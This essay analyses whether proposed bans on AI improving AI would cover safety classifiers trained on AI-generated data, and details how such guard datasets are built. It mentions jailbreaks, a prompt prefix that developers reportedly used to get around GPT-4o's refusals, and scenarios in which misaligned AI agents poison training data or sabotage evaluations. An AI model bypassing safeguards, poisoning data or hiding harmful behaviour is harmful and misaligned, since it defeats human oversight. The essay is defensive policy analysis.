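# Safety classifiers trained on AI-generated data, and whether bans on AI improving AI should exempt them

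## Guard models and the question of an exemption

A guard model, or safety classifier, checks whether a chatbot's inputs, outputs or both break a written safety policy. Developers train many guards on examples that another AI model has written or labelled. Several proposals to restrict AI would ban the use of AI systems to build or improve other AI systems, and whoever drafts such a ban has to decide whether it covers this training data.

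In its announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, uses mustard and mustard gas to illustrate what its guards should allow and what they should block. When a user asks for a mustard recipe, an input guard first scores how likely the request is to be harmful. The score is low, so the request goes on to the guarded model, the general-purpose model that answers users. An output guard checks the answer as the model writes it. In the system described in the technical paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the output guard gives a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one), each time estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. These scores also stay low, so the user gets the recipe.

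Suppose the user wants instructions for making mustard gas instead and tries a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around the model's safety measures. The disguised request may get past the input guard, but a useful answer still has to spell out the instructions, and the output guard reads that answer. If its score rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence. The operator chooses the threshold, and a lower one stops more dangerous answers but also more harmless mustard recipes. The user could also ask the chatbot to reply in a private code that the output guard cannot interpret, so Sharma and colleagues train the input guard to block attempts to set up such a code.

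### What training a guard changes

A language model produces text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software runs the model on a great many examples, measures how far each result is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with users do not change them. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a model whose weights are already useful, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

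A classifier, such as an email spam filter, is any program that sorts inputs into categories. Sharma and colleagues built their guards by fine-tuning language models to do this sorting. *Defensive M2S* (2026), a paper on running guards with less compute, credits Llama Guard with pioneering the approach. ShieldGemma and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are later examples. Such a guard has its own weights, so training it does not change the weights of the model it guards.

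The separation also has a practical use unrelated to legislation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard whose weights anyone can download, points out that a developer can update, calibrate, monitor and deploy a guard independently of the assistant behind it. The operator can also choose how the surrounding software responds to a verdict, such as by blocking the request, logging it, sending it elsewhere or passing it to a person for review.

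A guard needs examples of both permitted and forbidden content to learn to tell them apart. A developer can collect real messages and pay people to label them. The usual alternative is synthetic data, meaning examples that an AI model, called the generator model, has written, rewritten or labelled. Anthropic's method starts with a constitution, which here means a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The sample that Sharma and colleagues print lists explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden. People decide on the list, and the generator writes example prompts and answers for it. Anthropic says it produced these examples with Claude's help, so in this case a model from the same family as the guarded one helped make the guard.

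### Why a ban, and why safety data is a hard case for it

People who want limits on AI that improves AI worry about speed and supervision. Building a new model takes a great deal of human work on data, code and tests. If an AI system could do that work, and the model it built could do it better still, each round might be faster than the last, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe two harms that could follow. A company might hand so much of its research to AI agents that its staff stop noticing accidents, misuse or sabotage. Or capabilities might improve so quickly that governments and safety teams cannot prepare protections in time, a problem the paper calls adaptation lag. Clymer and colleagues call the mechanisms behind this second harm speculative and say they are highly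 uncertain whether rapid improvement would result. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in automating its own research, also says in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control over AI systems.

In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues start from that statement and observe that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Since then, Representative Ro Khanna has planned a Human Control Over AI Act, whose text was not yet public when Stan reported on it in *Civilizational extinction risk* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill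 to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI wants no AIs improving AIs at all under its plan *A Narrow Path*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather slow this kind of improvement than forbid it. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, he wants a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build a more capable successor, and compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Casar responded by renewing his call for a ban, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

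Whichever of these a legislature preferred, it would need to define AI improving AI, and safety data complicates almost any definition. One AI system writes training examples, and a second gets better at its job because of them. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which models generate synthetic data, train on it and become better at generating it, as one possible driver of runaway progress. In an interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna described his target as "AI that can train itself". Taken literally, that phrase might cover a company's use of Claude to write training examples for Claude's own filter.

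But the process produces a filter, and the worry about adaptation lag is partly that filters and similar protections arrive too late. Sharma and colleagues say a main advantage of their method is that it adapts quickly, because people can edit the constitution when a new threat appears and generate new training data from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. A ban broad enough to cover AI-written safety data would slow risk prevention too.

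A blanket exemption for "safety" is still unattractive. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents with bad goals could plant dangerous knowledge or aims in the training data they produce, and that an AI model assigned to evaluate other AI systems could sabotage the evaluation by failing to report harmful behaviour. Training data for a guard model is an obvious target for both. A dataset's good purpose is therefore weak evidence that the dataset is sound, and a drafter who wanted to exempt guard models would need another reason.

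### The separation test

One candidate rule, the separation test, is that a ban should permit AI-generated safety data if the data train only a separate guard and never change the guarded model's weights. A developer who trains a guard on a dataset and then fine-tunes the guarded chatbot on the same dataset fails both conditions, even if the guard came first and works well.

The test can treat the same training data differently depending on which model it trains. In Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic technique, a written set of principles guides the training of the chatbot itself. Constitutional Classifiers apply what Anthropic calls a similar process to guards. Suppose a developer has a synthetic exchange in which a user asks for mustard gas, labeled as harmful. The test permits the developer to train the output guard on it but does not exempt using it to teach the chatbot to refuse,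 although refusing such requests also makes the chatbot safer.

The rule is much narrower than an exemption for safety work. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period seems to include the broader exemption. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days and exempts safety work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes the restriction as applying to work on improving future models' capabilities. Both versions depend on the purpose of the work, which is hard for an outsider to establish, and a company could describe a lot of ordinary research as safety research to avoid the two-week wait. Under the separation test, an inspector would have to establish which data went into which training run, which is a more factual question.

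The rule is intuitively appealing, mostly because a guard does so little. Fine-tuning specialises it for one narrow task, which is returning a verdict. Anthropic's output guard returns a score, and *HaloGuard 1.0* returns a judgement of safe or unsafe with a policy category. Recursive self-improvement needs the product of one round to do useful work in the next, and a program that only returns verdicts cannot design an experiment or write training code. On this view, many rounds of improving guards would produce only a very good filter. Improving a guard also leaves the guarded model's weights unchanged, so an operator who switched the guard off would have the same chatbot, with the same abilities and faults.

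That argument is serious, and it looks close to sufficient for a guard that a company trains once, from data it then deletes. But in practice, the companies that train guards also go on building models.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a ban should exempt this practice depends on three further questions, and answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the others.

The developer of a guard model needs an exemption only if the ban's definition of "AI" covers the guard. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, sorts filters into safeguard language models, programmable guardrails for language models, and machine-learning filters that are not language models. The larger version of HaloGuard has about four billion weights and began as a general-purpose model from the Qwen family, so it would be odd to deny that it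 is an AI. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal signals instead of its text. Sharma and colleagues note that the labelled data from their method could also train simple classifiers of this type. A definition based on size might leave out the probe, and perhaps HaloGuard too, while one that covered everything a training process produces would include both.

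Whether training a guard model on AI-written data counts as "AI improving AI" depends on how the ban is worded. Some guards don't raise the question. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists Llama Guard's training data as collected and annotated, with no synthetic part. Where a generator did write the examples, people still wrote the constitution, picked the model to fine-tune and started the training run. That much human involvement might be enough under the 2024 red line, depending on what approval has to consist of. It would make no difference under a rule against any AI improving any other. A ban on strict self-improvement might not cover the case at all, since the generator and the guard are different models. A generator that only labels human-written messages contributes no text, but the guard learns to reproduce its labels, so it could influence the result more than a generator that writes examples to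 a human's specification.

**Do the benefits reach the guarded model?** The separation test depends almost entirely on this question. A lawmaker who applies it can accept that the guard is an AI and that the generator improved it, and still permit the data because the guarded model stays the same. But a developer could store the guard's verdicts on past conversations and later use them to choose training data for the guarded model. The data that trained the guard would then have indirectly shaped the guarded model's weights, and it is not obvious whether that counts as changing them. Some benefits require no change to the weights. Sharma and colleagues say they aim for safeguards that enable the wide deployment of language models with advanced scientific capabilities. A company with a reliable guard may release a model it would otherwise have withheld, which lets far more people use the model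 without making it more capable.

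## What the proposed bans would forbid

Suppose a company prompts its own chatbot to write a million examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, each about 500 tokens long. It then fine-tunes a separate language model with eight billion weights on those 500 million tokens and uses that model to guard the chatbot. Staff write the constitution, choose the model to fine-tune and start the training run. The project passes the separation test because the chatbot's weights don't change.

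None of the proposals below is law, and some exist only as a summary or a press report. The operative wording discussed here doesn't mention safety classifiers, so whether a proposal would forbid the company's project depends on general terms such as "major role", "training run" and "self-improve". The strictest proposal would probably forbid the project. The most detailed one would allow it, but for a reason largely unrelated to keeping the guard separate from the chatbot.

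### Found systems and the "major role"

The first safety condition in *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, is that AIs must not improve AIs. The policy enforcing this condition prohibits AIs from playing a major role in improving AIs but allows trivial help. It applies to what the plan calls found systems, meaning AIs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand.

The company's guard is a found system because nobody writes any of its eight billion weights. The training software sets them by gradient descent, a form of optimisation that calculates which small adjustment to each weight would reduce the guard's errors. People choose the examples and the size of each adjustment. The chatbot was made by the same kind of process, so in this project one found system helps to make another.

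The definition would also cover smaller guards. An activation probe might have only a few thousand weights, but it is still a found system if software fits them by optimisation. A list of banned words that an employee typed is not a found system, regardless of how well it works.

Early readers of the plan argued about how much this definition would forbid. One critic thought the condition on AIs improving AIs added little protection beyond the plan's other conditions, and would prove either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the definition had made the policy much less burdensome, because it covers only systems found by optimisation. ControlAI said this limits the policy to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most innocuous software alone. Another reader asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT,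 since gradient descent found their weights too. The reader thought the policy would still be fairly onerous if it did.

The two sides were comparing found systems with different totals, since these systems are a small share of all software but nearly all of what people now call AI. ControlAI's reply addresses a concern about ordinary software, but it doesn't help developers of guard models, which are fine-tuned language models and clearly meet the definition.

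So the case depends on the meaning of "major", and the chatbot's role looks large or small depending on the measure. The chatbot wrote every example in the fine-tuning data. But if the eight-billion-weight model had already trained on 15 trillion tokens of other text, those examples make up about one part in 30,000 of everything the finished guard learned from. People also made the important decisions: what the guard should block, which model to start from and when to train it.

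A better measure might be how much human work the chatbot replaced, because the fear behind the policy is that AI labour will speed up each round of AI development. The chatbot's role is major by that measure, since without it the company would have had to pay people to write a million conversations or make do with far fewer. Measuring by volume of text can understate the chatbot's role. If employees wrote the conversations and the chatbot only labelled each one harmful or harmless, it would contribute just one word per conversation, but those labels would determine what the guard treats as harmful.

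The company could also argue that it has made a new tool rather than "improving" an AI, because fine-tuning makes the eight-billion-weight model better at returning verdicts but may make it worse at everything else. This argument seems weak, because fine-tuning is a standard way to make a model better at a chosen job, and the plan's condition refers to AIs in general. The plan's wording probably forbids the project, and the company's best defence is that nobody has said how large a role must be to count as major.

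*A Narrow Path* is a campaign document, but it has contributed to legislative work. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reports that the group has drafted bills for the United Kingdom and the United States.

### A limit on computing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence. They define that as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They offer the draft as an illustration for negotiators, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist and that its numbers are guesses.

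The draft mainly limits how much computing a training run may use and what research people may do. It defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. The draft acknowledges that this may be too broad and says it should not apply to obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. A guard that interprets disguised requests easily fits the definition. A "training run" is any process that optimises an AI's parameters (its weights and similar numbers), explicitly including fine-tuning. The company's project is therefore a training run, and how the draft treats it depends on its size.

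The draft measures size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. It sets three limits:

| Size of the run | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the run in advance, submit its code and training data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, for any run | Prohibited |

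Post-training is any training that follows a model's first large run. Below 10²² FLOP a developer needs nobody's permission.

A common rule of thumb puts the computing for a language model's training at six operations per weight per token. For the company's guard, the sum is:

6 × 8 billion weights × 500 million tokens = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Training the guard takes about one four-hundredth of the compute set by the lowest limit, the reporting limit of 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, would take 7.3 days to reach that limit. The same chips would train the guard in about 25 minutes. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and the coalition must monitor only larger clusters. If the company retrained the guard every week for a year, it would use about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is well below the reporting limit even if an inspector added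 all the runs together. A single run would need more than 400 million examples to reach the limit.

The guard did not start from nothing, though. If its base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a much larger figure:

6 × 8 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

If the compute used to train the base model were counted, the guard would go from needing no permission to needing inspectors' approval. Training a twelve-billion-parameter base model on the same amount of text would take more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so any guard built from it would be illegal under that method of counting.

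The draft's definitions indicate that the computing used to train a base model does not count toward the limit on fine-tuning it. They treat pre-training (a model's first large run) and post-training as separate training runs, and the limits apply to each run. The commentary supports this reading. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so the coalition could not stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues therefore propose the 10²³ FLOP limit to prevent large modifications to these models. If the original training counted, each of them would already exceed that limit, and nobody could fine-tune them at all.

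If the base model existed before the agreement took effect, the company can fine-tune it without approval. A base model trained afterwards would have needed approval for its own training run, because 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP lies between the reporting limit and the prohibition. Neither the definitions nor the article on training explicitly rules out adding the compute from the two runs together, but the 10²³ FLOP limit is hard to make sense of if they are added.

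The draft permits the company's project because the run is small. It would also let the company fine-tune the chatbot itself on the same 500 million tokens, which the separation test does not permit. That run would stay below 10²² FLOP unless the chatbot had more than about 3.3 trillion weights. The computing limits apply equally to training a guard and slightly changing the model it protects. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those in advance, so they use computing as a proxy.

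Writing the examples is not a training run either, since the chatbot's weights do not change while it writes. The draft would let companies keep running existing chatbots on monitored chips. According to the draft, the AIs that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their ordinary operation to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence, but an AI able to substantially automate AI development would call for controls on its operation as well as on training. That assessment of existing AIs is more than a year old, and a revised draft might restrict the chatbot's writing of examples even if it still allowed the guard's training.

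### The research rules

Limits on computing become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training an AI to a given level of capability takes a third as many operations each year. Their Article VIII therefore also restricts research. It covers improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly advance capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing required, as well as some decentralised training methods and work on better AI chips.

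An international Research Controls division would classify restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent Banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it.

The company's project seems to fall outside both classes. The article permits and encourages research on specific applications that does not advance general cognitive capabilities, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specialised applications. A filter that only returns verdicts fits that description, although the article doesn't mention filters. The company is also applying a known method, which may not count as research.

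The situation would be different for engineers who invented a much better way to generate training data, because a laboratory could use it to train a general-purpose chatbot even if they intended it only for guards. The division would then have to decide whether the technique would significantly raise such a model's capabilities, and the engineers' purpose would not settle that question.

An undated version of the agreement on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is stricter. Its *Article VIII* restricts improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" if they would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. The improvement need not be significant, and this version has no clause permitting application-specific research. *Article II* includes data generation in its definition of these methods, but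 excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

The company prompts a finished chatbot, which the definition excludes, to generate training data, which the definition includes. The definition seems to cover this work, because the data change another model's parameters. The company could still use an existing recipe, since only improvements count. Research on better guards is more likely to fall under the ban. *Defensive M2S*, the paper on running guards with less computing, might be covered by the phrase about efficient use if its technique also worked on frontier models. The division could still class such work as Controlled and let it continue under monitoring.

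The November 2025 draft has two further provisions that might matter to a guard developer. One is a list of approved training techniques, but it applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP, so a company training a smaller guard would not have to check whether the list includes AI-written data. The other allows the coalition's technical body to authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A guard may not count as a "safety evaluation", which usually means testing what a model can do or is inclined to do, because it checks individual messages. The developer of an unusually large guard would have a stronger case under the draft's wider category of activities that the body's director-general considers safe. The United States or China could veto the exception.

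The director-general may change the computing limits or the scope of restricted research immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the coalition's executive council approves it. The guard is well below the computing limit. If the technical body cut the 10²² limit by a factor of three every year, to match the estimated progress in methods, the limit would take more than five years to fall to the size of the company's run.

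### What counts as human approval

The 2024 red line from the International Dialogues on AI Safety allows AI improvement that has "explicit human approval and assistance". The company's employees approved and assisted with this project by writing the constitution and starting the training run, so the red line, read literally, permits it.

It is less clear whether the employees must approve the project as a whole, the constitution, or the individual examples. At a minute each, reading a million examples would take one person about eight working years, so any real approval would have to rely on samples and summary statistics. A harder case is an automated version of the project, in which software might detect a new jailbreak, use the chatbot to generate examples of it, retrain the guard and install the new version overnight, all under permission that a manager gave months earlier. That permission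 would be explicit, but the process would involve little human assistance.

Clymer and colleagues' 2025 paper on autonomous AI development identifies this gap in the red line. It sets out minimum mitigations rather than a ban, so it gives no basis for judging whether the project would be lawful.

### The bills in Congress

The wording of Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is available only second-hand, through a summary that CNBC obtained from Khanna and whose main points Stan relayed on 29 September 2026. According to that account, the bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve". It would also ban models that, "on their own", rewrite their basic goals or the mechanisms that contain them and shut them down. Both bans would last until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had given its approval.

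The process is not recursive in the usual sense, because the guard that the company's chatbot makes does not improve the chatbot. That would change if the company later used the guard's verdicts to train the chatbot. The second part of the ban may be more relevant, because a chatbot that writes its guard's training data has some influence over its own restraints, although employees run the project, so the chatbot is not acting on its own. A guard may not count as a containment control either. The bill's reported criminal penalties list safeguards and containment systems separately, and the reported rules on escape deal with models leaving a laboratory and moving around the internet.

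Those penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. If "safeguards" includes guard models, the bill would make it a crime to switch one off, and a court might then hesitate to read the rest of the bill as forbidding the usual way of making one. The project could still need a licence, because the proposed agency would license the training and deployment of models. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and Stan does not distinguish the companies' chatbots from the smaller models around them. These conclusions rely on a journalist's paraphrase of a summary, and the bill's actual text could easily change them.

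In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced AI development". Their definition of superintelligence covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

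The guard does not meet this definition. It performs one task, and modifying it to hold conversations again would produce a fairly small chatbot. The chatbot that wrote the examples is more likely to meet the definition. If a regulator decided it matched people across a broad range of tasks, the company could not lawfully operate it, whatever it was writing.

The pause is harder to apply because the summary does not define advanced AI development or mention AI improving AI, training data or exceptions for safety work. The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. If it covered guards, the company could not retrain its guard against new jailbreaks in the meantime, although the summary does not say that people would have to stop using existing chatbots. Individuals who violate or circumvent the pause could face up to 20 years in prison,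 and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the corporate death penalty. So a cautious company lawyer might advise against retraining the guard even if the sponsors never intended to forbid it.

Reports conflict on whether the bill has been introduced. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called it "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, but MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it that day. The senator's office is the better authority, and Axios also noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the full text was not yet out.

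Another House proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track AI self-improvement. Rep. Whitesides's office says it responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Tracking would not stop the company, but NIST would face a similar definition problem if it had to decide whether producing AI-written data for a guard counts as self-improvement.

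### A waiting period

Amodei's waiting period applies to work on a more capable successor. A guard is not a successor to the chatbot, so the project appears to fall outside the rule. If the chatbot had been in use for long enough, the waiting period would be over anyway. The company could also cite the reported exemption for safety work in Anthropic's voluntary version.

The table applies each proposal to the company's project as described at the start, where staff are in charge and the data is not later used to train the chatbot.

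| Proposal and status | Is the project covered? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*: campaign plan, 2024 | Probably covered | "Found systems" includes the guard; "major role" has no clear measure |
| Scher and colleagues, limits on training: draft agreement, November 2025 | Not covered by the prohibition or the approval rule | The run is below 10²² FLOP, and the limits apply to each "training run" |
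| Scher and colleagues, research rules: same draft | Probably not covered | "General-purpose AI systems"; "application-specific" |
| Website version of *Article VIII*: undated treaty draft | Unclear for new methods; probably not covered for existing ones | "Improvements"; "data generation" |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety: red line, 2024 | Not covered if staff involvement is enough | "Explicit human approval and assistance" |
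| Human Control Over AI Act: planned bill, known from press accounts of a summary | Unclear, probably not covered by the ban; may need a licence | "Recursively self-improve"; "on their own" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: announced September 2026, known from its sponsors' summary | Not covered by the permanent ban; unclear under the pause | "Broad range of domains or tasks"; "advanced AI development" |
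| Amodei's waiting period: proposal | Probably not covered | More capable "successor" |

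## How AI-written examples become training data for a guard

Whether an AI played a "major role" in making a guard, or people gave enough "approval and assistance", depends on who did the work, which the phrase "trained on synthetic data" doesn't specify. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) had a model write the chatbot answers in their training data, but people at Meta labelled every example. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) at the games company Roblox had models write nearly half of the examples for Roblox Guard 1.0. Other models then decided which of those examples broke the policy.

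### From one rule to four training rows

Suppose a developer needs a guard for a chatbot that answers health questions. Staff write one rule saying that the chatbot may explain how medicines work but may not tell a particular person to start, stop or change a prescription medicine. Real guards have similar rules. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* includes a policy on regulated professional advice.

A constitution has to describe permitted content as carefully as forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues print one for a guard against chemical weapons. Its forbidden section covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The permitted section is much longer. It lists making a sandwich and explaining string theory, but also crimes such as counterfeiting money, hacking into hospitals and running a Ponzi scheme. These count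 as "harmless" only because they fall outside the policy, since this guard is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. In the health guard's data, a request for a fake passport would be labelled permitted for the same reason.

The next step is to divide the rule into narrow topics, such as changing a dose, stopping a course early or combining two medicines. A generator told only to "write questions seeking medical advice" tends to repeat the same few questions. HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policy files, divided into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories, and its developers generate examples for each subcategory. One person spending ten minutes on each subcategory could check them all in about twelve working weeks, so human approval at this level is feasible.

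Models can also help choose the topics. In *ShieldGemma*, a paper on Google's open guard models, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose four types of harm themselves and asked a language model for topics and subtopics within them. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard covering medicine, finance and law. They used software to collect technical terms from Wikipedia, then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to remove terms that seemed unlikely to come up in harmful requests. Three people voted on the remaining terms and kept 2,646, including 1,012 medical terms.

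The generator then writes simulated user messages. For the topic of changing a dose, it might write "bp was 150 over 95 this morning, should i just double my tablets". The missing capitals are deliberate, because generated messages tend to be tidier than real ones and a guard could learn to recognise the tidiness instead of the policy. HaloGuard's developers therefore show the generator a real or benchmark message and ask it to copy the length and tone.

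They also ask for a matching harmless example in the same call. It keeps the topic and most of the vocabulary but changes the user's purpose, such as "why do doctors double the dose of blood pressure tablets for some people". Without such pairs, a guard could do well in training by flagging every message that contains "double" and "tablets", and it would then block nurses and students too.

An ordinary chatbot would probably write harmless examples, such as questions about blood pressure tablets, but it may refuse to write the requests for chemical weapons that a guard against them needs. Sharma and colleagues use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Choi and colleagues got around GPT-4o's refusals by putting the phrase "I have an idea for a prompt:" before their instructions. In both cases, the developers had to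 omit or bypass one safeguard to build another. A law that penalised disabling safeguards, as Khanna's bill reportedly would, might need to specify whether it covers models that only the developer's staff can use.

A guard that checks the chatbot's output also needs example answers, both good and bad. Choi and colleagues used an early version of Mistral 7B, which complies with harmful requests more readily than current models do, to write the compliant answers, and Google's Gemma 3 to write the refusals. For the health guard, a generator could answer the question about doubling tablets by sending the user to a pharmacist, which gives an example where the question breaks the rule but the answer doesn't.

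The developer then creates more examples by rewriting these. A model can paraphrase a message, translate it or wrap it in a jailbreak. Ordinary software can make some changes without AI, such as converting text into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The result still counts as synthetic data if a model wrote the original.

Of the 1,249,000 records in HaloGuard's training and evaluation sets, 779,141 are translations and 469,859 are in English. Four models translated the records, each handling particular groups of languages. An early version of the pipeline translated only the harmful messages, and the resulting guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers corrected this by also translating the harmless message paired with each harmful one. Each translation keeps the label of its English original, so one wrong label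 can be repeated in many languages.

After these steps, the developer of the health guard has four finished training rows:

| Text that the guard reads | Label | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|
| "bp was 150 over 95 this morning, should i just double my tablets" | Forbidden | Generator, copying the style of a real message |
| "why do doctors double the dose of blood pressure tablets for some people" | Permitted | Generator, writing a harmless twin |
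| "Ma tension était à 150 sur 95 ce matin, je double mes comprimés ?" | Forbidden | Translation model, with the label copied from the English |
| The first question, followed by the answer "I can't tell you whether to change your dose, but a pharmacist can check it with you today." | Permitted | Generator, writing an answer that follows the rule |

The first three rows can train an input guard and the fourth an output guard. In this version, people wrote the rule and approved the topic, and models wrote everything in the first column. The labels came from the generator's instructions, so a message it wrote as an example of forbidden content is labeled "forbidden". These labels take little effort to produce, but they are wrong whenever the generator doesn't follow its instructions.

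Filtering removes some of those errors. Sharma and colleagues use another model to find and delete cases where the generator refused to write the example, because refusals labelled "harmful" would teach the guard to treat refusals as harmful. When HaloGuard's developers asked a model to translate a message into Swahili, it refused in Swahili, and their English keyword filter missed the refusal. They now compare the meaning of each translation with that of typical refusals. Another model checks records against the constitution and sometimes rewrites a bad record instead of deleting it, so one model can write a message and another can change it without anyone reading either version.

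The last part of the training data is a pool of harmless examples that have little to do with the rule, such as requests for recipes or help with homework. A guard trained only on medical questions might flag any unfamiliar message. Sharma and colleagues collected their pool from outside contractors and did not use conversations from Anthropic's users. HaloGuard's pool of 216,137 records came mostly from the same generation process, although it covers ordinary topics like programming and daily life.

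### Who sets the labels

Some questions could fall under either half of the health rule. A user might ask, "forgot this morning's tablet, ok to take it now?" The leaflet in the packet has the same answer for everyone, so giving it could count as general information. But the user is asking about their own prescription. Because the rule doesn't settle which half applies, the person or model labeling this example is making policy.

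People labelled the examples used to train Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues started with a public Anthropic dataset of conversations and kept only the human's first message from each. An internal version of Meta's Llama model wrote new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, experts who usually look for ways to make models misbehave, then labelled each message and answer and assigned each a category. This produced 13,997 prompts and responses. About three-quarters (roughly 10,500) went into training, and the rest was used for evaluation.

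*HaloGuard 1.0* describes Llama Guard's training data as collected and annotated. That is true of the messages and the labels, but a model wrote the answers. So even Llama Guard, the most human-made of these guards, used synthetic data. A rule against any AI-written training data would have covered it, though a rule about who sets the labels would not.

Zeng and colleagues also relied on human labels, but they made much more use of models to produce the examples. Google's Gemini models generated 50,000 user messages and 50,000 pairs of messages and answers. For another 20,000 examples, one model criticised a batch for being too easy or too repetitive, and a second wrote new examples in response. With 14,000 examples from an older Anthropic dataset, the total came to 134,000.

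Having people label all of these would have been expensive, so the developers selected 15,000. Software grouped similar examples together, and an earlier Gemma model estimated the probability that each one broke the policy. The developers favoured examples with probabilities near 50 per cent, where the model was least certain, but kept some confident predictions in case they were wrong. Three people labelled each selected example, and the majority label was used. The developers used 10,500 examples for training, a number chosen to match Llama Guard, and 4,500 for testing.

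ShieldGemma's makers then added altered copies of the training examples to make the guard fairer. A model swapped identity terms, such as one nationality for another, and people checked the results and removed bad ones. Each copy kept the label of the original example.

People decided the final labels, but models wrote most of the examples and influenced which ones people saw. Raters would never see a topic that the generator never produced. But the method does send people the hardest examples, and the question about the missed tablet could well be one of them. At a minute per judgement, three raters making 15,000 judgements each would need about 750 hours in total. Having three raters label each of HaloGuard's 1.26 million records at that pace would take more than thirty working years, which helps to explain why developers of larger datasets used models to label them.

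At Roblox, Nandwana and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model the company's policy document and asked for messages that might trick a chatbot into breaking the policy. Three other models answered the messages. Then larger models, Mistral Small and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each exchange violated the policy. People wrote the policy and labelled a separate set of examples for calibrating the judges.

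The developers used GPT-4o as a reference for the judges' quality. It found about 90 per cent of the violations that human experts had identified, and flagged about 9 per cent of the exchanges that the experts considered acceptable. The judges that set the labels might have done better or worse. If a judge consistently labelled one kind of question differently from the experts, the guard would learn the judge's version of the policy.

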